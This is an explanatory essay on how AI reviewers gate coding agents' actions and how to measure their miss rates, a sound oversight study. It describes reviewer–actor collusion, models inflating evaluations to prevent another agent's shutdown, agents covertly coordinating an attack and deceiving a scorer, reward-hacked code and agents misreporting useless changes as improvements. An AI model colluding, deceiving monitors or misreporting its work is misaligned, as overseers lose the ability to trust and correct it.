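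These results about labels are reassuring, but they can't show whether the models go easy on their own actions, because a weaker model wrote all the transcripts. Anthropic chose this design so that a grader's ability to recognise its own work would not affect the result. Khullar and colleagues found the largest effect when models graded their own work, which this design excludes.

Labels may matter more on other tasks. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labelling work as the judge's own or as another model's biased the verdicts. Labels are easy to remove, so a developer loses little by leaving them out.

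Older research asks whether models prefer their own writing to that of others, a tendency called self-preference. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that they do, and that the models best at recognising their own text favoured it most. A reader of their forum post pointed out that this result could occur without favouritism, because two copies of a model tend to give the same answers. A shared error can therefore look like leniency in any test where the judge compares different pieces of work. Khullar and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the action fixed.

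Later work suggests that the early tests exaggerated self-preference. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) identified a confound in the usual method and estimated that correcting it could reduce measurement error by 89.6%. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* found no significant self-preference in an experiment that removed each model's stylistic cues, after accounting for the quality of the work and the strictness of each judge.

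Some of the self-preference effect may be real when the judge can recognise its own work. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) had models grade answers against a list of criteria and measured self-preference as a ratio, with values above 1 meaning that judges favoured their own output. On programming problems, the ratio was 1.88 for answers that the judge correctly identified as its own. Familiarity did not explain all of this preference. Among the answers that judges found most predictable, the ratio was still 1.48 on programming problems, though only 1.03 on health questions.

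The most relevant finding for code review is that models seem to have little bias towards their own company's code. *The Quiet Bundling* tested Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.3 in Codex, and neither rated its own company's code more favourably. For a developer choosing a reviewer, the brand therefore matters less than whether the reviewer is continuing the actor's conversation.

### Tirole's supervisor and the price of silence

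Economists have studied collusion between supervisors and the people they supervise since at least the 1980s. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1986) describes an organisation with three levels. A principal, such as the owner of a firm, hires an agent to do the work and a supervisor to report on it. The principal can't observe the quality of the work directly and has to rely on the report.

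In an example from Tirole's 1985 working paper, the agent makes parts, some of them faulty. The supervisor inspects a sample and reports the number of faults, but can understate it. If the owner can see every payment between the two, the solution is easy. The owner pays the supervisor a fixed wage, so the supervisor gains nothing by lying, and ties the agent's pay to the report.

Secret payments can give a supervisor a reason to hide an agent's faults. Suppose, for example, that the owner deducts 100 from the agent's pay for each reported fault. The agent would pay the supervisor up to 100 to keep quiet, and a supervisor on a fixed wage loses nothing by accepting. More generally, if *d* is the deduction and *r* is the supervisor's reward for reporting the fault, the two together gain *d* − *r* by hiding it, so they have a reason to collude whenever *d* is larger than *r*. In Tirole's extreme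 case, where the owner learns about quality only through the report, the supervisor becomes useless and the owner would not hire one.

Tirole notes that the bribes an agent gives a supervisor are usually favours of some kind, not money. A reviewing model can favour the actor without a bribe if it already has the same goals as the actor. This could also happen if a developer trained both models with a reward for every completed task, because approval would then benefit both. The reviewer would resemble a supervisor whose bonus depends on the agent's output. A reviewer that gains nothing from the task is closer to a supervisor on a fixed wage, who reports honestly as long as nobody can bribe him.

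Some of Tirole's remedies carry over to models. The owner can link the supervisor's pay to later evidence of quality, and a developer can grade a reviewer on how approved actions turned out. Organisations also limit a supervisor's discretion with impersonal rules, much as Claude Code's hard-deny rules apply regardless of the reviewer's judgement. Because long relationships make secret deals easier to sustain, organisations hire outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. A developer can prevent such relationships with little effort by giving the reviewer no memory of earlier work with the actor.

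Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extend the model to a supervisor who accepts a payment to stop monitoring. A colluding reviewer could similarly approve actions without examining them. Its reasoning would then contain no sign that it had noticed a fault, and to an observer it would look like a reviewer that approves actions automatically.

### What AI collusion would require

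To collude with an actor, a reviewer has to recognise it as another model, share an aim with it, have some way to coordinate, and expect not to be caught. All four conditions must hold, so collusion is no more likely than the least likely of them.

Recognising the actor is probably the easiest part of collusion. The reviewer's instructions state that it is judging an AI agent, and where one model does both jobs, the reviewer could guess that the actor is the same model. But knowing that the actor is an AI is not enough to know that it is an ally. A gate that shows the reviewer the agent's tool calls but not its prose, as Claude Code's does, also removes much of the style by which a model might recognise its own output.

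It is much less certain that the actor and reviewer would share an aim. Copies of a model come from the same training, so if training left the model with a goal its developers did not intend, both copies would have it. OpenAI says Auto-review should not count as protection in this kind of case. But the copies receive different instructions. The actor has a task to finish, while the reviewer's task is to stop bad actions, and deleting a colleague's branch doesn't obviously serve an aim they share. An ordinary wish to complete the user's request doesn't give the reviewer a reason to lie.

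If the actor and reviewer are copies of the same model, they might coordinate without exchanging messages. Each could reason that the other would think as it does, and the reviewer could approve whatever the actor seems to want unless the action looks like a test. However, the reviewer usually sees little of the session, so it would have to work out which bad actions serve their shared aim and which are mistakes. The actor could leave a signal in a command or code comment, but this would create evidence. If the reviewer instead approved every doubtful action, a test could detect the rise in its miss rate.

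The risk of exposure depends mostly on the developer. With no tests, the risk is low, because a wrong yes rarely attracts attention. Suppose a share *q* of the bad actions that reach the reviewer are planted tests, and the reviewer can't tell which. It gains *G* from approving a real one and loses *P* if it approves a test. Approving then pays on average only if:

(1 − *q*)*G* > *qP*, or *q* < *G* / (*G* + *P*)

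If the penalty for getting caught colluding is nine times the reward for succeeding, the reviewer has no incentive to collude when at least 10% of the bad actions it sees are planted tests. This assumes that the model weighs penalties against rewards in this way, which nobody has shown. The tests must also look real, because a model that can spot them could pass every test and collude the rest of the time.

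### What the evidence shows so far

AI control researchers look for ways to use models safely even if the models are trying to subvert oversight, and they plan for the risk that copies of a model will collude. Khullar and colleagues cite collusion as a hypothesis, not an observed behaviour, and think their results are very unlikely to reflect deliberate collusion. The results still complicate the search for it, because a model with no hidden plan can produce the same pattern of approvals. Leniency towards its own actions would therefore not prove that a model was scheming, and it could still make the model an unfair reviewer if scheming were ruled out.

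Some experiments have come closer to collusion by giving the reviewer another agent to protect. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* repeats parts of a 2026 study by Potter and colleagues in which a model evaluates another agent and a bad result leads to that agent's shutdown. In one scenario, the model scores 20 of the agent's outputs against a benchmark, and the researchers chose the outputs so that an honest reviewer would fail the agent. Across the five models in the replication, reviewers favoured the other agent in their evaluations. They favoured it more when the records described a history of good collaboration, as Tirole's argument about long relationships would predict. The replication confirms the direction of the effect but not its size, and the results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points.

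When the agent was replaced with a human employee who would lose their job, the four models tested protected the person about as much, so this does not look like solidarity among AIs. The models may be reluctant to harm any colleague, which is still a fault in a reviewer. This motive should be weaker when a reviewer is deciding whether to approve an ordinary tool call, because a refusal doesn't threaten the actor's existence.

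The replication also offers some evidence of the awareness that separates collusion from the other two explanations. When Kimi K2.5 protected another agent against its instructions, its reasoning mentioned the conflict and gave a justification in 99% of cases, according to a classifier. That analysis seems to cover scenarios where the model moved the other agent's files to safety, so it may not apply to inflated grades. More reasoning made Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 less protective but made Gemini 3 Flash more protective.

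Outside experiments on collusion, the best-documented case of models working together against their developer's wishes involved only actors. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI, roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents joined partly because they were inclined to help their "peers", and that some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists agents adopting one another's goals as one of the causes.

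The incident makes two of the conditions for collusion more plausible, because agents with different tasks came to share an aim and found a way to coordinate that nobody had given them. It provides less evidence about reviewers, because the agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and tried to deceive it instead of seeking its help. There seems to be no documented case outside experiments in which an AI reviewer knowingly passed a bad action to help the actor.

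Such a case would be hard to confirm, as the investigators' own experience shows. They had far too much material to read by hand, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse the transcripts, although agents running the same model had taken part in the incident. Wijk and colleagues found that it often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing, and they worry that its summaries were too charitable. They did not catch it lying, but they could not rule out that it had, and they doubt they would have noticed.

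## When several AI reviewers share the job

A developer who doubts one reviewer can add a second and let either of them block an action. However, panels of models often miss the same faults. In these correlated errors, each reviewer has a blind spot and would miss the fault even if it worked alone. Panels can also fail through diffusion of responsibility, where a reviewer that could catch a fault checks less carefully because others are checking too.

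Suppose each of two reviewers misses 17% of bad actions when working alone, and their errors are independent. Together they would miss about 3%. If each checked less carefully because of the other and missed 41%, the pair would miss 17%, the same as one reviewer working alone. In general, if a reviewer misses a share *m* of bad actions alone and *m*′ alongside another, the pair is safer than one reviewer alone only if *m*′ < √*m*.

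A developer can measure diffusion of responsibility by giving a reviewer the same actions twice and changing only whether the prompt mentions other reviewers. *They'll Verify. They Just Won't Act* (Sidot, 2026) found that one AI reviewer blocked a harmful code change in 41% of runs when its prompt said it was the only security check, and in 30% when its prompt said it was one of several. This difference could be due to chance.

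Reviewers may also be less strict when they know that work has passed an earlier check. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) tested reviewers on code that passed an automatic check without solving the problem. The reviewers blocked most of it, but most of them wrongly accepted more of it when they could see that it had passed. The code was written to pass that check, so passing was no reason to trust it.

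### Teams that leave the safety check to someone else

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It compares single agents with teams running the same Claude model on two tasks. In the first, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, because catching 95% meant treating 27 of the 28 septic patients in the 100-patient test, which alone would cost $1,080 per patient. The second task was to recommend 50 news articles that were popular but contained almost no misinformation. Those goals also conflicted, because most of the popular articles were false.

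Each team had a project manager, who split the work into eight parts, and eight coders, who could not message one another. For the first task, the safety score was the share of septic patients caught, and for the second, it was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation. The table shows how many percentage points the teams scored below single agents.

| Model | Sepsis | News |
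|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. So a developer can't predict a team's behavior from tests of a single agent or from the team's results on a different task.

To trace the cause, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent ran the finished program on real data, saw that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. On the sepsis task, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. The gap shrank to 18 points after the researchers adjusted for testing, 17 after they also adjusted for seeing the harm, and 4 after they added attempts to fix it. The three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap on this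 task, but only 16% on the news task, which was not statistically significant. The researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them, so even the 84% doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

Agents in teams tended to stay within their own part of the work, even when they saw harm they would have tried to fix if working alone. Developers often want this, since an agent that rewrites other agents' work can also cause trouble. The manager had never given any coder the job of checking the whole program, so this behavior also differs slightly from relaxing because someone else is checking. Together with Sidot's weak result, this suggests that who has the job of checking matters more than how many others are present.

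Srinivasan and colleagues tried several ways to close the gap, but none worked reliably. They made each coder's work wait for approval from a dedicated reviewer, a fellow coder or the manager. They also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system, told every coder that it was personally responsible for safety, and had coders report concerns to the manager. A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, but not consistently elsewhere.

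Two changes worked best together. The manager named one coder as safety lead, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file, and published a safety specification before dividing up the work. Having a lead helped mainly because teams then tested the program and fixed problems more often. The specification barely changed those behaviours but seems to have made each agent's decisions more cautious. With both changes, teams matched or beat single agents on the sepsis task and came within a few points on the news task for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind. In a separate test on consulting proposals, teams of Opus 4.1 agents with an independent ethics lead scored higher on ethics than a single agent.

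The same problem could occur with the script that deletes old branches. One reviewer approves the name pattern, another the date filter and a third the delete command, and each part is correct on its own. But nobody checks the whole script against the real list of branches, so nobody sees that it would select a colleague's work for deletion. A developer should therefore make one reviewer responsible for the combined result and let it block the action.

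The study has limits as a guide to approval gates. It covers only Claude models, and because no program could meet both goals, a team with a lower safety score usually did better on cost or views. Srinivasan and colleagues assume that the single agent's compromise is the right one, which is reasonable when a missed case is fatal.

*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) defines diffusion of responsibility as an outcome where several agents share responsibility, which obscures who is accountable. The paper proves that two agents can avoid this only by letting one decide alone, and that larger groups have to elect a single decider. At a gate where either reviewer can block, both could have prevented a wrong approval, so they share the blame. Giving one of them the only vote would make blame clear but remove the other's power to block. A safety lead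 can avoid that loss if the other reviewers keep their vetoes.

### How an unverified claim comes to look authorised

A reviewer may also rely on a check that never happened. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) studies what happens when one agent passes on a claim that an action is authorised but drops the warning that nobody has verified the claim.

Hu wrote 40 requests that would be fine with real authorisation and risky without it, such as giving a contractor temporary access to a dashboard. Each reviewer saw every request in four versions. One had no claim of authorisation, one included a planning agent's claim marked "UNVERIFIED", one included the unmarked statement "this action is authorized", and one included a claim marked as verified. The table shows how often each model approved.

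| Reviewer | No claim | Marked unverified | No mark | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 67% | 78% | 85% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47% | 83% | 91% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | 50% | 88% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75% | 9% | 98% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 5% | 60% | 61% |
| Mistral-7B | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 30% | 65% | 88% | 86% |
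| Gemma-2-9B | 56% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40% | 6% | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77% | 48% | 100% | 100% |

Five of the models clearly responded to the warning, approving far more often without it. The others approved most requests despite the warning. Qwen2.5-3B's approval rate rose from 4% to 99% when it read a claim marked as unverified in the note. For nearly every model, an unmarked claim led to approval about as often as a verified one.

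The warning often disappears even without an attacker. In 60 summaries of such notes, models stated the authorisation as plain fact 10% to 13% of the time. Memory notes, which agents shorten to save space, lost the warning 36% to 90% of the time across five models. When Hu passed the requests through a summariser, a memory step and then a reviewer, approval of risky requests rose from at most 5% to between 57% and 81%, depending on the reviewer.

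With the warning in place, however, reviewers also rejected 47% to 100% of safe requests, and after the summary and memory steps they rejected none. Youden's index fell from 0.38 to 0.19 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.49 to 0.33 for Qwen2.5-7B. It rose from 0 to 0.43 for Qwen2.5-14B, because that model had been refusing everything.

A stronger summariser only partly helped. It kept the warning's wording 98% of the time instead of 59%, but reviewers still approved 43% to 48% of risky requests. The summaries described the action as authorised and mentioned at the end that verification was not available. Telling reviewers to reject unverified claims removed the effect in two Qwen models, made it worse in a third, and led Llama to refuse many requests with verified authorisation.

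Hu therefore proposes attaching the status to the claim as structured data, which the reviewer reads directly before deciding. In the branch example, a record might hold the claim "the owner agreed to this deletion", its source, and a status field set to "unverified". A summariser could reword the claim but not change the field, and only a program that had checked the owner's reply could set it to "verified". Claude Code checks a task before a subagent starts, which guards against a similar loss, but this check relies on a model's reading of the text.

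Hu did not build or test this remedy. Most of the models were also small and old, so current reviewers may handle warnings better. The results for Mistral-7B suggest that a status field won't help if the reviewer ignores it, and a fixed rule that blocks any action with an unverified status would be safer for high-stakes actions.

### Loops in which an agent accepts its own work

Agents that run unattended often work in a loop of making a change, judging whether it helped, and starting on the next one. If the agent's own verdict decides whether a change stays, no second reviewer checks it, and the next change builds on any mistake.

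*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) tested three gates with an agent that edited a website to attract more sign-ups. Each gate had three runs of six changes, for a total of 54 changes. After each change, a simulator that the agent couldn't reach calculated how many of a fixed group of visitors would sign up. The agent described all 54 changes as improvements, but 56% left sign-ups unchanged or reduced them.

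| What decides whether to keep a change | Changes that did not help, accepted | Improvements accepted | Sign-ups at peak | Sign-ups at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own verdict | 100% | 100% | 95 | 77 |
| A stronger model reading the change | 40% | 63% | 100 | 87 |
| Measured sign-ups | 0% (by design) | 100% | 113 | 113 |

Only the first gate relied on the agent's claims, and it accepted all 18 changes it received. In one of its runs, three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. The agent then added customer praise and an email form. These additions looked sensible, but sign-ups fell to 91.

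The stronger model could read the files and the changes but not the sign-up figures. Its Youden's index was about 0.22, so its verdicts were somewhat better than chance. It accepted a new banner and list of benefits that reduced sign-ups by 23, and rejected some changes that worked. When success instead meant meeting a written list of requirements, the same model accepted no useless changes, while the agent still approved all of its own changes. The stronger model's main problem on the first task was therefore a lack of evidence.

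This was a pilot with one agent model and a simple formula for sign-ups, so the size of the effect may differ in other settings. The formula also rewarded removing an email verification step, which the stronger model had sensibly rejected because it would attract unverified accounts. Park and Choi describe a real web service with a similar problem. Over about six weeks, its loop accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed at zero or flat.

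*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) classified fifty published loops and found that half relied mainly on fixed checks such as tests, 11 on a model judge, and one on a person. But tests help little if the agent writes them badly. In *FeatureArc* (2026), where agents add features to software in stages, 73.8% of stages ended with the agent's own tests passing. Only 52.7% of those stages passed hidden tests, barely more than the 50.4% for all stages.

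A loop can be much stricter about accepting changes when it measures results on separate tasks. *Veritas* (2026) describes a loop that tried to improve a system for generating verifiers and accepted only four of 32 rounds of changes.

### When an extra checker makes a system less safe

Scott Sagan considered a similar problem in nuclear security. After the September 11 attacks, experts urged the United States to post more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he warned that this could backfire in three ways. Adding guards can create a common-mode error, a single fault that defeats several protections at once. Guards can shirk because they expect others to act. Managers can also overcompensate, taking more risks because they feel protected.

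When any one reviewer can block an action, adding another makes the system less safe only if the new one changes what the others do or causes harm itself. Adding a reviewer that can overrule a block, like the second stage in Claude Code, is riskier.

Overcompensation could easily cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. Suppose the second reviewer cuts the miss rate from 17% to 8.5%, and the developer then gives the agent broader permissions, so that it attempts 150 bad actions instead of 50. Wrong approvals would rise from 8.5 to about 13.

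Adding a protection can also add danger. Institutional Investor retells Sagan's example of an aircraft with two extra engines, which is less likely to lose all its power but more likely to have an engine explode. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. Similarly, an AI reviewer that can run commands or hold passwords gives an attacker another model to hijack, though one that can only return a verdict poses little risk of this kind.

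The effect of shirking depends on how quickly each guard's effort falls as guards are added. If each of *n* guards has a chance *e* of stopping an attack, and they act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ. In Sagan's example, a single guard has a 75% chance, and each added guard lowers everyone's chance by 15 percentage points. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) compares this with milder assumptions, in which each added guard cuts everyone's chance by 15% or 5% of its current value.

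| Guards | Each loses 15 points | Each loses 15% | Each loses 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, adding a third guard makes the site slightly less safe. Under the mildest assumption, extra guards keep helping but soon add very little. Bunn points out that nobody knew which assumption was right, and that adding guards could also make each one more effective, because guards who expect to lose a fight may run away. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's three mechanisms and found support for two, common-mode error and shirking.

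Bunn recommended using mock attacks to measure how security actually changes as guards are added, but guards know when an exercise is under way and are less likely to shirk during it. A developer can give the same bad actions to one, two and three AI reviewers without telling them it is a test, and stop adding reviewers when the combined miss rate stops falling.

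## Measuring how often a gate approves what it should block

A gate's log doesn't show which actions were bad, so developers need another source of bad actions to measure its miss rate. They can collect real incidents, plant bad actions, write ambiguous tasks, audit a sample of approvals, or compare pairs of cases that differ in one fact. The same gate can look safe or almost useless depending on which method they choose.

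### Real incidents leave out the mistakes nobody noticed

Test cases drawn from real incidents are realistic, but they include only bad actions that someone noticed. Anthropic took its 52 overeager actions from sessions in which an employee denied the action or someone flagged it afterwards. Unnoticed bad actions are probably harder to recognise, for a model as well as for a person, so the reviewer's 17% miss rate is probably too low. If there were one unnoticed bad action for each of the 52, and the reviewer missed half of the unnoticed ones, its true miss rate would be about 34%.

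Medical researchers face a similar problem, called verification bias. Doctors rarely do a biopsy on someone whose scan looks normal, so they seldom discover what the scan missed. As *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains, confirming only the positive results makes a test look more sensitive than it is. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 patients:

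- The scan looks abnormal in 100 patients. Seventy-five of them have a biopsy, and 50 have cancer.
- The scan looks normal in 400 patients. Forty of them have a biopsy, and five have cancer.

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan missed five of 55 cancers, or 9%. But if the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans are typical of all 400 with normal scans, about 50 of the 400 have cancer, and the scan missed 43% of all cancers.

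Anthropic's set is also small. With nine misses in 52 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, at 95% confidence. Narrowing that to five percentage points either way would take roughly 220 cases. Anthropic reports a rate of 6.6% for the first stage alone, which works out to 3.4 of the 52 actions, so the published rates may be averages over several runs. Repeated runs show more reliably how the reviewer handles these 52 actions, but they add no new actions, so most of the uncertainty remains.

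### Seeded tests and the rule of three

A seeded test can include any number of bad actions, and a developer can repeat it after every update. When Anthropic used this method to compare auto mode with human testers, auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

A test that uses actions written in advance covers only the kinds of mistake its designer thought of. If a model writes the test cases, it may leave out actions it doesn't recognise as bad, which are the ones a similar reviewer would miss. Such a test can also hide a model's leniency toward its own output.

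A gate that catches all of 100 planted actions could still have a miss rate of up to about 3%. If a gate's true miss rate is *p*, the chance that it misses nothing in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, a shortcut called the rule of three.

The rule applies to the prompt-injection test that Trajectory Labs ran for Anthropic, in which none of the 720 attacks on each Claude model in auto mode succeeded. If all 720 attacks were independent, the upper bound on the success rate is 3/720, or about 0.4%. But the testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each. If all ten runs of a scenario would always have the same result, there were only 72 independent trials, and the bound is 3/72, or about 4%.

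The right answer probably lies in between. If *r* is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, the 720 attempts are equivalent to about 720 / (1 + 9*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, that is 131 attempts, and the bound is 2.3%. The same uncertainty affects the 5.83% result for GPT-5.6 Sol under Auto-review, because its 42 successes could have come from as few as five scenarios.

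These bounds apply to the whole system and are very weak evidence about auto mode's reviewer, because only about two of 2,160 attacks on the Claude models succeeded even with the gate off. If the reviewer had faced two harmful actions and blocked both, its miss rate could still be as high as 78%. The testers had also optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and attacks designed for the newer models might succeed more often.

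When some attempts succeed, a developer can account for repeated runs of the same scenario by resampling whole scenarios. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this for comments on 82 scientific papers. It drew 82 papers at random with replacement, recalculated the result, and repeated this 10,000 times to see how much the result varied. This doesn't work when no attempt succeeded in any scenario, because every resample will also have zero successes. The developer then has to use 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of scenarios.

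The rule of three also gives an upper limit on the catch rate when a gate catches no defects. The food-ordering gate that Zhang and colleagues studied caught none of the 23 defects that human review had confirmed in 100 conversations. Its catch rate for defects like those was therefore at most about 13%, so its miss rate was at least about 87%.

### Ambiguous tasks and matched pairs

Researchers use ambiguous tasks to find out when a reviewer fails. These tasks produce many bad actions quickly, but the researchers choose how many requests are ambiguous, so the resulting miss rate does not describe everyday work.

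A developer can still use a miss rate measured on one kind of bad action by weighting it by that kind's share of all bad actions. Suppose a fifth of the bad actions in a company's traffic come from ambiguous requests, and the reviewer misses 70% of those and 11% of the others. Its overall miss rate is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 11%, or about 23%. The developer can check the one-fifth share only against real traffic.

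Matched pairs can show why a reviewer makes mistakes. Yang and colleagues had reviewers judge the same actions with and without a statement of scope, so any consistent difference had to come from the statement. This design gives a clear answer from few cases. When the researchers added the statement, misses fell from 16 to two. A single miss rate from a small sample is much less precise. Claude Code missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions, so its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 72%, which is too wide a range to be much use.

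McNemar's test compares a gate's verdicts before and after a change, counting only the actions whose verdict changed. If 14 verdicts change and all 14 go from allow to block, chance alone would produce such a lopsided result about once in 8,000 tries. Verdicts also vary from run to run, so a careful developer would run each version several times.

Testing a reviewer on pairs of cases with opposite correct answers, such as a harmful command and a similar safe one, also reveals whether it allows or blocks everything. The pairs do not show how often each kind of case occurs in practice.

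### Auditing what the gate approved

An audit can find ordinary mistakes that nobody has noticed and no test designer has imagined. The auditor draws a random sample of approved actions and checks whether each should have run. ACEDS's *There is no one size fits all sample size* describes a similar check, the elusion test, which lawyers use when software sorts documents for a court case. They read a random sample of the documents set aside as irrelevant to estimate how many are actually relevant.

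The miss rate is the share of bad actions that the gate approved, so the auditor has to count the bad actions it blocked as well. Suppose the gate approved 10,000 actions and ten of them were bad. Only 0.1% of its approvals were wrong, but if it correctly blocked 40 other bad actions, it missed 20% of the bad actions. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) draws a similar distinction between a total error rate, which divides by all decisions, and a false negative rate. When errors are rare before any checking, the total error rate is low even if the checking is poor.

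Small audits give unstable results. In the cancer example, finding one cancer instead of two among the 40 normal scans would lower the estimated miss rate from 23% to 13%. Cronin and Vickers also describe a published study of a cervical cancer test with 435 participants. The study reported a sensitivity of 100% after correcting for verification bias, but it had found no missed cases to base the correction on. Finding one would have lowered the sensitivity to 70%.

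Auditors also miss defects. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently check 80 conversations. One flagged 15 as having defects and the other flagged nine, with eight in common. In seven of their eight disagreements, one person had missed a real defect.

### Correcting for an imperfect labeller

Reading thousands of approvals takes a lot of time, so developers often have a model label them. The model will flag some good actions and pass some bad ones. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this problem in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Let *a* be the share of actions the labeller flags, *s* its sensitivity (the share of bad actions it flags) and *t* its specificity (the share of good actions it passes). Then:

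true share of bad actions = (*a* + *t* − 1) / (*s* + *t* − 1)

Model errors can substantially affect Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, in which a model found serious unrequested harm in 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions and 6.3% of the manual ones. Anthropic gives no error rates for that model. If it detects 80% of harmful sessions and wrongly marks 1% of the others as harmful, the corrected shares are 1.8% for auto mode and 6.7% for manual. If it wrongly marks 2%, they are 0.5% and 5.5%. Both corrections make auto mode look better relative to manual, provided the model's error rates are the same in both groups.

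The correction works best with an accurate labeller. In the study of scientific reviews, GPT-5.4 judged whether two comments made the same point. It correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 different pairs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the formula's denominator is Youden's index, and that the correction becomes unstable when this index is small.

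When a judge misses most bad items, a small error in its estimated specificity can greatly change the corrected share of bad items. This would be a problem for the lenient judges that Jain and colleagues tested, most of which caught under 25% of invalid feedback. For example, suppose a judge with 25% sensitivity flags 5% of items. The corrected share of bad items is 9.1% if its specificity is 97%, but 4.8% if its specificity is 96%. If a judge flags nothing, no correction can recover the true share.

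Even lenient judges can be useful if there are enough human labels to correct for their errors. Jain and colleagues estimated each judge's error rates from human labels on feedback from five models. They then predicted the share of valid feedback from another model to within 1.2 percentage points. Without correction, the worst single judge was off by as much as 17.6 points.

A small set of human labels gives only rough values for *s* and *t*, which adds uncertainty to the estimate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, provide a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. In one of their examples, the judge correctly identifies 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, and an interval ten percentage points wide requires about 200 human labels. They recommend labelling a few cases of each kind first, then adding more of whichever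 kind contributes most to the uncertainty. At a gate, that is usually the acceptable actions, because false flags on the many good actions can outnumber the bad actions. A labeller with 99% specificity would wrongly flag about 100 of 10,000 approvals, when perhaps nine were wrong. Having a person check every flag is therefore better than relying on the formula alone.

The correction also assumes that the labeller is as accurate on the audited actions as it was on the human-labelled ones. This assumption may fail for approved actions, because the gate has already missed every bad action among them. If the labeller tends to miss the same kinds of bad action as the gate, it will catch a smaller share of these than of bad actions in general. A developer should therefore measure the labeller's sensitivity on bad actions that the gate approved.

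### Finding some shared errors without labels

Gorbett and colleagues describe a way to detect some false agreement without knowing the right answers. They give two models a pair of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim. The share of pairs on which this happens is the consistency floor, and the true rate of false agreement can't be lower.

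In their worked example, two models judge 100 pairs, and both accept the false claim in ten. In six of those ten, both models also accept the true claim, so the floor on the rate of shared errors is 6%. In the other four, at least one model rejects the true claim. The check misses these shared errors because it only counts pairs where both models contradict themselves.

The hardest case is a shared flip, in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no analysis of unlabelled verdicts can distinguish a shared flip from two correct answers, because swapping which claim is true would leave every verdict unchanged.

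After the researchers removed the models' tendency to say yes, the floor detected 30% to 78% of false agreements between their outputs, depending on the dataset. But the floor falls toward zero for models that rarely contradict themselves, even if they share many errors, so a low floor is not evidence that two models are safe to pair.

At a gate, a developer could apply the check to the facts behind an approval. For example, one statement could be that every branch a command would delete belongs to the user, and the other that at least one belongs to someone else. If the actor and the reviewer each accept both statements when asked separately, they share an error about ownership. The statements have to be exact opposites, because if both could be true, accepting both wouldn't guarantee an error. Commands don't usually have opposites like this; deleting a branch and keeping it, for example,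 might both be acceptable.

### Why published miss rates range from 7% to 93%

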